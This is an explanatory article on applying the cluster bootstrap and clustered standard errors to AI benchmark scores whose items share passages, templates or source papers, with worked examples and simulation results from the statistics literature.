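# The Cluster Bootstrap for AI Benchmark Scores with Correlated Items

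## Benchmark scores as clustered data

A benchmark, or evaluation suite, is a set of questions and tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure an AI model. A grader scores each answer, and the headline number is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. That percentage is uncertain because it is an average over a limited number of items. The cluster bootstrap estimates this uncertainty when observations come in related groups. The analyst repeatedly resamples whole groups at random from the data and measures how much the result varies. In psychology and medicine, a group is often the set of repeated measurements from one person. Benchmark items don't come from repeatedly measured people, so the analyst has to decide what to treat as a group.

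Suppose a benchmark called the passage suite has 100 reading passages with ten questions on each, for 1,000 items in all. Model A gets 70% right and model B gets 67%. Both models answered each question once with the same prompt template (the standard wording around each question), and one grader marked all the answers. Could the 3-point gap be due to chance?

How much a benchmark score would vary depends on what changes when the evaluation is repeated. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model could score slightly differently on the same questions. Using new questions would add further variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from new answers prediction noise, the variation from new questions data noise, and the two together total noise. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and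 another gets 52. If neither model's answers ever vary, rerunning the test gives the same scores every time, so the second model is certainly better on those questions. But a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move each count by about five, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that the second model is better at questions of that kind.

### Standard errors and the ordinary bootstrap

The standard error measures this movement as the standard deviation that a score would have across many repeats of the study. For n independent items, it equals the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. When every item is scored right or wrong, this is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of items answered correctly. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on which a model that solves half has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

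A 95% confidence interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 42% to 58% for that model. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage. A method whose 95% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time is bad, even if each interval looks sensible.

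The ordinary bootstrap estimates the same standard error by simulation. A computer draws 164 items from the 164, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the score on this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the recomputed scores is the estimate, and the range holding the middle 95% of them can serve as a confidence interval. This is more work than necessary for a simple average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model evaluation, sees no need for bootstrapping unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

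Both routes assume that the items are independent draws, and in the passage suite they are not.

### Items that share a source

When a benchmark asks ten questions about one passage, a model that misreads the passage is likely to miss several of them. Items can also be correlated in less obvious ways. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and counted how many an automated reviewer caught. Two errors in the same paper share its writing style, field and way of explaining things, so a reviewer that catches one is more likely to catch the other. A confidence interval that treated every planted error as an independent trial would be too narrow.

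A cluster is a group of observations that may depend on one another but are independent of the observations in other groups. In the passage suite, the ten questions on each of the 100 passages are a natural candidate for a cluster. The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. In the simplest setting, it equals the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If it is 0, a model's result on one question does not help predict its result on another question from the same passage. If it is 1, the model gets all ten questions on a passage right or all ten wrong, so the 1,000 items hold no more information than 100 items, one from each passage.

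The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. With equal clusters of size m, it is 1 + (m − 1) × the intraclass correlation. With ten questions per passage, it ranges from 1 when the intraclass correlation is 0 to 10 when the correlation is 1. Standard errors grow by the square root of the design effect.

Clustering can make benchmark scores much less precise. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school-level word problems from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across tests was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each test had ten variants of each of ten templates. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, which by the textbook formula should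 raise the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.8, but the measured factor was nearer 3.5. Qiu attributes the difference to the tests with 100 templates, which used so much of a small template pool that their scores varied less than the formula assumes.

Sharing a source doesn't always matter this much. Qiu also analysed SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software repositories, and found that the repository accounted for 3% of the variance in outcomes for the median system tested. A shared source is a good reason to suspect correlation, but the strength of that correlation has to be estimated from data.

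### Which column is the subject?

The best human study for comparison is a sleep study that many statistics students meet early. *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) uses it to introduce the lme4 software. In the study, 18 people slept three hours a night, and researchers recorded each person's average reaction time every day. The table has 180 rows and three columns, for the subject, the day and the reaction time.

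Nobody would call that 180 independent observations. Some people are slow on every day, and some deteriorate faster than others. Bates and colleagues fit

reaction time = (251.4 + a) + (10.47 + b) × day + error,

with times in milliseconds. The numbers 251.4 and 10.47 are fixed effects, coefficients common to the whole population: the average person starts at about 251 milliseconds and slows by about 10.5 a day. The letters a and b are random effects. Each subject has their own a and b, and the analyst treats them as draws from a distribution, here with standard deviations of about 25 milliseconds for a and 6 milliseconds a day for b. A regression with both kinds of effect is a mixed model (a "model" in the statistician's sense, not an AI system).

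In *Analysis of variance* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman lists five conflicting definitions of fixed and random effects. Under one that is useful for evaluations, effects are fixed if the analyst is interested in the effects themselves, and random if the analyst is interested in the population they come from. An effect can therefore change from fixed to random if the analyst's goal changes, even with the same data.

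In the sleep study, the subject is the natural cluster because researchers recruit people and then collect several measurements from each. Deen and de Rooij (2019), in *ClusterBootstrap*, argue that resampling should in general reflect the original sampling. The cluster bootstrap therefore resamples people and keeps each person's measurements together.

An evaluation table has more columns, and several could play the subject. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, expects one row per scored answer, with columns for the item, the model and the score, and optional ones for the subset of the suite and the attempt number. Adding the source passage, the prompt and the grader gives this:

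| Column | Nearest counterpart in the sleep study | In the passage suite | Could it play the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Days of short sleep, the effect under study | A and B | Only for claims about AI models in general |
| Source passage | The person | 100 passages | Yes, for claims that extend to new passages |
| Item | One measurement of that person | 10 per passage | Yes, if items are independent of one another and each has several attempts |
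| Prompt | The instructions to the participants | 1 template | Yes, for claims that extend to other wordings |
| Attempt | An immediate repeat of a measurement | 1 per model and item | No, attempts are the repeated measurements |
| Grader | The timing equipment | 1 grader | Yes, for claims that extend to other graders |

The difference between models A and B takes the place of the 10.47. It is the fixed effect, the quantity the whole exercise is about. With scores of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a simple mixed model of the passage suite would be

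score = β₀ + β₁ × A + u + w × A + error,

where A is 1 for model A's answers and 0 for model B's. The coefficient β₁ is the average advantage of model A, which the data put at 0.03. Each passage has its own u, for how easy it is in general, and its own w, for how far it favours model A more or less than the average passage does. Differences between items on the same passage, and luck in the answers, fall into the error.

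The models stay fixed because the claim is about A and B specifically. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate second-language learners' writing and speech acts, recommends treating models as random when the conclusion is about competent language models in general, and allows treating them as fixed or random otherwise.

### Nested and crossed factors

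Every question in the passage suite belongs to exactly one passage, so items are nested in passages, much as the daily measurements in the sleep study are nested in people. If the evaluators asked the models every question under each of five prompt templates, prompts and items would be crossed. In the rating tutorial's main design, responses are crossed with every combination of prompt and model, and repeated runs are nested within each combination.

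If questions are only nested within passages, an analyst can divide the table into 100 blocks, one per passage, and treat the blocks as independent. If passages are also crossed with prompts, the blocks are no longer independent, because questions from different passages share a prompt whose wording could raise or lower scores in all 100 blocks together.

Psychologists have known a version of this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates it with a thought experiment. One experimenter wants to show that some measure, say response time, is higher for nouns than for verbs, tests a group of participants on a selection of each, and finds a significant difference. A second experimenter uses other words and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Their arithmetic was correct, but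 both drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general while accounting only for the chance selection of participants and not of words. The same problem can arise when testing language models, because the questions are still a selection even though there are no participants.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Whether the selection of questions matters depends on which of two quantities the evaluator wants. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the items in the suite, while generalised accuracy is performance on the population of all potential items similar to them.

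In symbols, let pᵢ be the probability that a model answers item i correctly on any one attempt. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the N items in the suite. Generalised accuracy is the expected value of p for an item drawn from the population. The observed score estimates both, and is the same number either way, but its error is different. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, set out the two variances for N independent items with R attempts at each:

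- for benchmark accuracy, W/(N × R)
- for generalised accuracy, (V + W/R)/N

W is the average variance of a single attempt around its item's own pᵢ, and V is the variance of p from item to item. V appears only in the second line. Someone who asks about these exact items faces no item-sampling error, because a repeat would use the same items and their spread in difficulty would not move the score. More attempts shrink W/R towards nothing but leave V alone. (Clustered items make the second variance larger still.)

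Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. The model scores 50% on every run, so its score has no error as a measure of benchmark accuracy, but V is at its maximum.

Real suites can come fairly close to this. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent coding problems. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. They found that pooling one model's 495 runs and treating them as independent typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on those 99.

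Wang thinks benchmark accuracy is rarely the right target unless the specific questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with a published question list or a set of important open problems. Ye is more accommodating and considers it legitimate for comparing two models on the same published benchmark. Both positions seem defensible, but a reader who sees "A beats B" on a leaderboard will usually take it as a claim about ability, and therefore about generalised accuracy.

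A claim that goes beyond the observed data is more demanding because it needs a population. Miller assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population. Few real suites are sampled this way. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems from a coding website, and they concede that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation. If the passage suite consists of 100 news articles, no interval computed from the 1,000 answers can extend the result to contracts or poems. The evaluator has to argue separately for the target population, meaning the items, prompts, models or graders that the claim is supposed to cover beyond the observed ones.

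For the passage suite, suppose the claim is that model A answers questions better than model B on passages of this kind, with this prompt and grader. The target population is then the passages from which these 100 could plausibly have come, together with the questions that the suite's authors would have written about them. The prompt and grader are fixed. A claim that also covered other prompts or graders would need more data, because this table has only one of each and so can't be used to measure how scores vary between them.

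## How the cluster bootstrap tests a fixed effect

The cluster bootstrap estimates how much β₁, model A's average advantage, might have differed from 0.03 if the passage suite had used a different 100 passages. It resamples the original passages to build new sets of 100 and recomputes β₁ on each set.

### The algorithm

For G clusters (100 in the passage suite), the computer takes these steps:

1. Draw G clusters at random, with replacement. In a typical draw, about 37 of the 100 passages don't appear at all, and others appear two or more times.
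2. Keep all the rows of every drawn cluster. Each passage has 20 rows, one for each model's answer to each of its ten questions.
3. Give repeated clusters new labels, so that a passage drawn twice counts as two passages.
4. Refit the regression to the new table and store the coefficient, β*.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times. MacKinnon (2021), in *Fast cluster bootstrap methods for linear regression models*, gives 999, 9,999 and 99,999 as common choices.
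6. Turn the stored coefficients into a standard error, an interval or a test.

*Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (Loy and Korobova, 2021) describes the same procedure, apart from the relabelling, under the name "cases bootstrap". Economists often call it the pairs cluster bootstrap.

In the passage suite, step 4 doesn't need regression software. Both models answer the same ten questions on every passage, so β₁ is the average of 100 passage differences, where each difference is A's share of correct answers on a passage minus B's.

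Step 2 distinguishes the method from the ordinary bootstrap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in language models, resamples "the cluster and never the row", but could not do so for one set of results. The researchers had kept only an overall rate from 670 generated answers to 52 prompts, so they had no rows to group. They instead used a standard interval for a proportion, computed as if there were 52 observations. The cluster bootstrap requires every score to be saved with its cluster label.

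Relabelling matters whenever the refit uses the labels. If a passage appears twice under one label, a mixed model will estimate a single random effect from its 40 rows and count one passage too few. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a tutorial on software for medical data, gives people drawn more than once distinct identifiers so that they remain separate clusters. It also recommends re-estimating everything the analysis estimates from the data in each resample. If an evaluator weights questions by a difficulty estimated from the same answers, step 4 includes estimating those weights again, because holding them fixed would leave out part of the uncertainty.

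### From stored coefficients to a test

As in the ordinary bootstrap, the standard error is the standard deviation of the stored results. If it is 0.014, the normal 95% interval is 0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.014, or about 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points. The percentile interval instead takes the middle 95% of the coefficients. With 5,000 coefficients in ascending order, Deen and de Rooij use the 125th and the 4,875th as endpoints. They also offer a bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which adjusts the endpoints for bias and skew.

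The analyst can use the 95% interval as a test, rejecting the hypothesis of no difference at the 5% level if the interval excludes zero. Statisticians call this inverting the interval.

The studentised test, or bootstrap-t, takes more work. The analyst computes t = β̂/s, where β̂ is the original estimate and s is its cluster-robust standard error, a formula that allows any correlation inside a cluster. Each resample then gives its own coefficient and standard error, and from them

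t* = (β* − β̂)/s*.

The p-value is the share of resamples in which t* is further from zero than t. The formula subtracts β̂ rather than zero because the resampled passages come from data in which model A leads by 3 points, so 0.03 is the true value in the simulation. Subtracting zero is an easy mistake, and it would make the t* values gather around t. About half of them would then be further from zero than t, so the p-value could hardly fall below 0.5, however large the real difference was.

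Both approaches work when there are many clusters. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) explains why the studentised version should become accurate with fewer clusters. The rate at which a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis differs from 5% by an error that shrinks as G grows. The error shrinks faster when bootstrapping t than when bootstrapping the coefficient itself, because with many clusters t follows the same standard normal distribution whatever the variance of the data. This advantage matters most when there are few clusters.

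So far every resample has come from data with a 3-point gap. The wild cluster bootstrap instead imposes the null hypothesis, which redrawing passages can't do. It generates datasets with β₁ set to zero and checks how often they produce a t as extreme as the observed one. The analyst refits the regression with β₁ fixed at zero, takes the residuals, and for each passage tosses a coin to decide whether to keep all its residuals or reverse all their signs. Adding these back to the fitted values gives a new dataset. In the passage suite, each simulated β* is then the average of the 100 passage differences with random signs, and the t* values centre on zero.

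MacKinnon usually prefers this restricted version and suspects that the pairs cluster bootstrap performs worse because it does not impose the null. But each run of the restricted version tests only one value of β₁, so to get an interval, the analyst has to test many candidate values and keep the ones the test does not reject. With 100 equal clusters, I expect the two methods to agree closely, so the simpler interval is a reasonable default.

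### Why redrawing clusters gives the right variance

Take G independent clusters of m observations each. Let ȳ_g be the mean of cluster g, and let τ² be the variance of cluster means in the population. Because the clusters are the same size, the overall mean ȳ is the average of the G cluster means, so its true variance is τ²/G.

The bootstrap draws G cluster means independently from the observed ones. A single draw has variance (1/G) × Σ(ȳ_g − ȳ)², and averaging G draws divides this by G:

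bootstrap variance = (1/G²) × Σ(ȳ_g − ȳ)².

The sum of squared deviations has expected value (G − 1)τ², by the same result that leads textbooks to divide a sample variance by n − 1. Hence

expected bootstrap variance = ((G − 1)/G) × τ²/G.

On average, the cluster bootstrap variance is (G − 1)/G times the true variance, where G is the number of passages. With 100 passages, the variance is 1% too small and the standard error is half a percent too small. With ten passages, the variance would be 10% too small.

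The argument does not depend on how questions within a cluster are correlated. Questions on a passage may all be equally correlated, or neighbouring questions may be more alike than distant ones. Either way, the dependence affects τ², which we can estimate from the spread of the observed cluster means without modelling the dependence. The same algebra applies to β₁, with passage differences in place of cluster means.

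Redrawing single items underestimates the variance because it ignores the cluster means. The estimate is close to σ²/(G × m), where σ² is the variance of one observation, but the true variance is larger by a factor equal to the design effect. With ten questions per passage and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the item bootstrap would give about 36% of the true variance and a standard error 40% too small.

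### What has to hold

The clusters must be independent, or the variance of their average isn't τ²/G. A prompt shared by all the passages can make the clusters dependent, and relabelling them doesn't fix this. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites Peter McCullagh's proof that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed random effects.

There must also be many clusters. The variance formula is nearly right even for moderate G, but an interval also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) states the standard large-sample result for a case where each item is a cluster of several related judgements. If the items are independent draws and the scores are bounded, the bootstrap distribution approaches the normal distribution that describes the estimate's real sampling error as the number of items grows. A benchmark scored 0 or 1 meets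 the second condition.

Finally, no cluster may contain too large a share of the questions. Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen (2017), in *Validity of Wild Bootstrap Inference with Clustered Errors*, prove their results assuming limits on how fast cluster sizes grow as the number of clusters increases. If one passage supplied 500 of the 1,000 questions, for example, β* would depend mainly on how many times the computer drew that passage.

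The cluster bootstrap doesn't assume normality or a correct set of random effects. *Bootstrapping clustered data* (Field and Welsh, 2007) compared two ways of modelling clusters, one of them the random-effect model. The cluster bootstrap's variance estimates were consistent under both, meaning they approach the true values as the data grow. The residual bootstrap, which resamples a fitted model's residuals, was consistent under the other model but not under the random-effect model.

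### Which level to redraw

Data often have more than two levels, as when a suite has several passages from each book or several attempts at each question. Ren, Lai and colleagues (2010) proved in *Nonparametric bootstrapping for hierarchical data* that redrawing the highest level and keeping everything beneath it intact works better than redrawing a lower level.

A simulation by Wang, Reiser and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Bootstrap Methods for Mixed Model Analysis of Longitudinal Data*, shows the cost of going too low. They modelled a school study in which researchers measured each student six times and each classroom received one of two treatments. They simulated 500 datasets, each with 92 classrooms of five students, and computed 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples of each dataset. With 500 datasets, a method whose real coverage is 95% should score between 93.1% and 96.9%. The percentile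 intervals did as follows:

| What the computer redrew | Coverage, intercept | Coverage, treatment effect | Coverage, time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 96.0% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Students | 85.6% | 85.6% | 95.4% |
| All random effects and errors, from the fitted model | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Only the lowest-level errors, from the fitted model | 56.0% | 54.6% | 95.2% |

Redrawing students kept each student's six measurements together but ignored the similarity of classmates, so the intervals for the intercept and the treatment effect were too narrow. The type of interval made little difference when classrooms were redrawn.

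The time trend was unaffected because the simulated classrooms differed in their general level but not in how fast their students improved, and a classroom's level cancels out of a student's change over time. Similarly, when two models answer the same questions, the passage's general difficulty, u, cancels in the difference between A and B. But w, the extent to which a passage favours A more than usual, doesn't cancel, so redrawing questions is safe for β₁ only if w hardly varies. Redrawing passages is safe either way, and it can matter a great deal for a single model's accuracy, which corresponds to the intercept.

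If the computer also redraws questions within each drawn passage, it counts some of the noise in an average twice. The observed mean of a passage already depends on which ten questions its author happened to write, so the spread among passage means already includes that noise. Deen and de Rooij do suggest a two-step draw when researchers sampled at both levels, for instance some classes and then some children from each class, following their principle that resampling should imitate the original sampling. Loy and Korobova say much the same.

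If questions on a passage share a common effect and are otherwise independent, then with ten questions per passage and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the two-step variance is about 25% too large and the standard error about 12% too large. At a correlation of zero, the variance is nearly twice what it should be. The resulting intervals are conservative, so they won't create a false difference between models, but they can cause a real one to be missed. Redrawing questions alone makes sense if the passages are fixed and the claim concerns only new questions about those same passages.

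### When the mixed model omits a random effect

A mixed model can also give a valid test of β₁ if its random effects are specified correctly. Deen and de Rooij simulated what happens when they aren't. They based their data on an antidepressant trial in which patients kept a mood diary, and let patients differ randomly in both starting mood and change over time. They varied the number of patients (16, 32 or 64), the intraclass correlation (0.05, 0.30 or 0.50), and whether all patients had the same number of measurements, and simulated 200 datasets for each of the 18 combinations.

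Each dataset was analyzed with the cluster bootstrap, using 5,000 resamples and BCa intervals, and with three mixed models. One model was correct, one omitted the differences between patients in change over time, and one added an unnecessary quadratic trend with its own random effect. All four methods had similarly little bias. The model that omitted the differences between patients had much lower coverage than the others and too many false positives, and it did even worse when patients had unequal numbers of measurements. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was slightly below 95% overall but satisfactory with 32 or more patients. The correct mixed model did slightly better.

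In the passage suite, the equivalent mistake is to include u in the model but leave out w. The model would then allow passages to differ in difficulty but assume that A's advantage is the same on all of them, and its interval for β₁ could be much too narrow. The cluster bootstrap doesn't require the analyst to decide whether to include w.

Deen and de Rooij point out that they generated the data from a mixed model, which guarantees that the correct mixed model comes out best. An analyst with real data doesn't know which model is correct. With 200 datasets, even a perfect method's measured coverage will often be off by two or three percentage points, but the model with the omission was off by more than that, so chance is unlikely to explain its failure.

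### Bootstraps that rebuild the data from a model

Other bootstraps for clustered data generate new scores from a fitted mixed model. They differ in how much of the model they rely on.

| Bootstrap | What the computer redraws | What the analyst must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Whole clusters of observed rows | The grouping |
| Parametric | Random effects and errors, from fitted normal distributions | The whole model, including normality |
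| Residual | Estimated random effects and residuals, separately | The model's structure, with independent errors of equal variance |
| Random-effect block | Estimated random effects, plus residuals from one cluster at a time | The model's structure, with a similar error pattern in every cluster |

The residual version needs a correction because a mixed model shrinks its estimates of random effects towards zero. Redrawing the uncorrected estimates would understate the variation between clusters. Reluga and Sperlich (2022), in *Simple bootstrap for linear mixed effects under model misspecification*, centre and rescale the estimated effects and residuals before redrawing them.

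*A Proportional Random Effect Block Bootstrap for General Clustered Data* (Tho, Chambers and Welsh, 2025) extends the block version to clusters of unequal size, to random slopes such as w, and to errors that are correlated from one measurement to the next. The procedure rescales the estimated random effects to match the fitted variances and assigns one to each cluster at random. For each cluster, it then picks a donor cluster, with larger clusters more likely to be picked, and draws residuals from it. If successive errors are correlated, it removes the correlation before the draw and restores it afterwards. Finally, it adds the sampled random effects and residuals to the fitted values and refits the model.

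They tested it on simulated data with 100 clusters, whose sizes ranged from 4 to 45 observations in the most uneven random-slope design. It kept coverage close to 95% for every parameter, whether the errors were normal, strongly skewed or correlated. The parametric bootstrap's coverage was too low for several variances when the errors were skewed. In the random-slope designs, the ordinary cluster bootstrap did reasonably well with normal and skewed errors. With correlated errors, its coverage was too low for the variances of the errors and the random intercepts, but refitting a model that allowed for the correlation restored its coverage.

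Those shortfalls concern estimates of how much clusters and errors vary, not the fixed effects. An evaluator who wants to know whether A beats B has little to gain from the more elaborate method. (The paper gives both 100 and 500 as the number of datasets per setting, so small differences in coverage shouldn't carry much weight.)

Wang and colleagues got a much worse result for the cluster bootstrap when they repeated their school simulation with log-normal errors. Coverage of the treatment effect fell to 22% when the bootstrap redrew classrooms, and no method exceeded 28%. Log-normal errors are always positive, and the simulation as they describe it doesn't subtract their mean. That would shift the intercept away from its nominal true value, but it should raise scores equally under both treatments, so the low coverage of the treatment effect remains unexplained. Tho and colleagues centred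 their skewed errors at zero and found no such drop in coverage. I would put more weight on their result, which also fits the theory.

The cluster bootstrap also keeps right-or-wrong scores valid. It redraws passages with their observed scores, so every score is still 0 or 1. Adding random effects and errors to the fitted values of a linear model instead produces impossible scores such as 0.4 or 1.2.

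A related method gives each cluster a random weight instead of a whole number of copies. Pang and Welsh, in *The generalised bootstrap for clustered data*, show that the weights need a variance of one. In the ordinary cluster bootstrap, the number of times a cluster appears has variance (G − 1)/G, which causes the small shortfall in the derivation.

### Log-odds and score differences

The bootstrap measures the uncertainty of whatever the analyst computes in step 4. With right-or-wrong scores, the analyst can compute different quantities, such as the coefficient for model A in a logistic mixed model or the leaderboard gap. Logistic regression models the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer, so the coefficient is model A's advantage in log-odds on a given passage. The leaderboard gap is the difference between average scores over all passages.

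Suppose half the passages are easy and half are hard. Model B gets 90% right on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones, and model A doubles the odds of a correct answer on both. A then gets 94.7% and 66.7%. A averages 80.7% and B averages 70%, a difference of 10.7 points. The logistic mixed model's coefficient is log 2, or 0.69. Deen and de Rooij's software refits a logistic regression without random effects to each resample. That regression compares the odds of the two averages, so its coefficient is 0.58.

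All three numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities. In a linear model for a balanced suite, the distinction disappears because the average effect within passages equals the effect on the average. In a logistic model, the distinction can affect even the test, because when passages differ in how far they favour A, the average log-odds advantage can be zero while the average score difference is not. An evaluator who reports a gap in percentage points should therefore store that gap in step 4, and shouldn't attach a p-value from a logistic mixed model to it.

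## Choosing which group of items to resample

The passage suite has only one obvious grouping, but in a real suite a question may share a passage with some questions, a language with others and a subject area with others. One grouping can give an interval two or three times as wide as another. The right choice depends on how the items were selected for the suite. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short companion to Miller's guide, recommends clustering on the "unit of randomization", which in a reading test is the passage.

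### Finding the unit

An analyst can usually find the unit by reconstructing the suite's history:

1. List the builders' choices in the order they made them. In a reading test, they picked passages, wrote questions about each passage, and then had each model attempt each question one or more times.
2. Cross out any choice that left nothing to chance. If a company tests a model in all ten languages that its product supports, those languages aren't a sample from a larger set.
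3. Take the earliest choice that remains. It gives the largest groups that the builders drew independently, and each group contains everything they later made from it.
4. Check that no two groups share material. If the same article appears twice under different titles, its two sets of questions belong in one cluster.

| How the items arose | Group to redraw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions about one passage | The passage | DROP and RACE-H, two reading tests |
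| One problem in several languages | The problem, with all its translations | MGSM, a mathematics test |
| Many variants of one template | The template | GSM-Symbolic |
| Several errors planted in one paper | The source paper | The test of automated reviewers |
| Several attempts at an unrelated question | The question | HumanEval, run repeatedly |

Translated questions are easy to cluster incorrectly. MGSM has 250 school-level problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Grouping the questions by language would give ten clusters, but they would not be independent because every problem would appear in all ten.

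The unit can also be larger than the most obvious group. Suppose the builders of the passage suite had picked 20 books and taken five passages from each. The book would then be the unit, as the classroom was in the school simulation. If passages from the same book are unrelated, resampling books still gives nearly the right variance on average, but the estimate is less stable because it is based on 20 groups instead of 100.

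Many suites come with no record of how their builders chose the items. An analyst can then compute the standard error at every plausible level of grouping. If it grows from question to passage and again from passage to book, scores within the same book are probably correlated. With few books this comparison is noisy, so a smaller standard error at the book level isn't a good reason to choose that level.

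Sometimes items belong to two overlapping groupings, as when each item combines a source paper with a question template. Clusters resampled by paper still share templates, but resampling by template instead is unreliable when a suite has only three or four.

### The standard error of an average score

Once the analyst knows the unit, an average score needs no simulation. Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error, borrowed from the social sciences:

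clustered SE² = naive SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the overall average. The naive standard error treats all questions as independent. The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error is larger than the naive one. If the results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to the naive one.

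If D is the sum of the deviations sᵢ − s̄ within a cluster, the clustered variance is ΣD²/n², summed over clusters, apart from a trivial difference between n and n − 1. With G equal clusters of m questions, n is G × m and D is m times the gap between the cluster's mean and the overall mean, so the variance is (1/G²) × Σ(ȳ_g − ȳ)². This equals the bootstrap variance derived earlier for redrawing whole clusters. Thousands of redraws would only approximate what the formula gives directly, which is why Miller thinks evaluators need a bootstrap only for complicated sampling schemes or estimators.

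Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of their ratio, which is how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
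| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score. It asks about 16 questions per passage on average, against three or four in RACE-H, and the results within a passage are also more strongly correlated. If the clusters were all the same size, these ratios would imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.09 for RACE-H, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.54 for DROP. (The DROP figure is probably too high, because unequal clusters also increase the error.)

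These corrections are large. Miller concludes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models probably published intervals that were too narrow for reading tests, and recommends printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. A reader who sees "9,622 questions, 588 clusters" can take the number of clusters into account when judging how precise the score is.

### The passage suite with clustered errors

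Model A got 70% of the 1,000 questions right. The naive standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 67.2% to 72.8%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2 and ten questions per passage, the design effect is 2.8, so the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 357 independent ones. The standard error rises to 1.45 × √2.8 = 2.42 points, and the interval widens to 65.2% to 74.8%.

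The analyst can get the standard error without estimating the intraclass correlation, by computing model A's score on each passage, taking the standard deviation of those 100 scores and dividing it by √100. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 24 points. If the questions were independent, it would be about 14.5 points, and dividing by √100 would give the naive standard error again.

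Builders who want a more precise score gain more from adding passages than from adding questions. Doubling the number of passages would reduce the error from 2.42 to 1.71 points, while doubling the questions to 20 per passage would reduce it only to 2.24. No number of extra questions on the same 100 passages could bring it below 2.05. Repeated attempts are limited in the same way, because they also leave the passages unchanged.

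Some evaluators first run part of a suite to learn how variable the scores are. Miller recommends drawing whole clusters for this. Questions drawn individually would include few pairs from the same passage, and the correlation can be measured only from such pairs.

All these figures are for model A's score. The 3-point gap between A and B needs a separate calculation, because both models were tested on the same passages.

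### Clusters or strata?

Questions on the same subject are often correlated, because a model that knows some law will tend to answer many law questions correctly. These questions form a cluster only if the benchmark's builders sampled the subject and could have drawn another in its place. If the builders included the subject on purpose and would include it again, it is a stratum, meaning a fixed category. Treating subjects as clusters and treating them as strata have opposite effects on the confidence interval.

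Suppose the 100 passages cover five subjects, with 20 passages on each, and model A averages 80%, 75%, 70%, 65% and 60% on them. The overall score is still 70%, and passage scores still have a standard deviation of about 24 points. The analyst then has three options:

| Role of the subjects | What the computer redraws | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 20 passages from each subject | 2.32 points | 65.5% to 74.5% |
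| Ignored | 100 passages from the whole suite | 2.42 points | 65.2% to 74.8% |
| Clusters | Five whole subjects | 3.16 points | 63.8% to 76.2% |

With strata, every resample has the same mix of subjects, so differences between subjects can't move the score. With clusters, a resample might contain the 80% subject twice and the 60% subject not at all, and it would then score well above 70%. (Five groups are far too few for the bootstrap to be reliable, so even the widest of these intervals is probably too narrow.)

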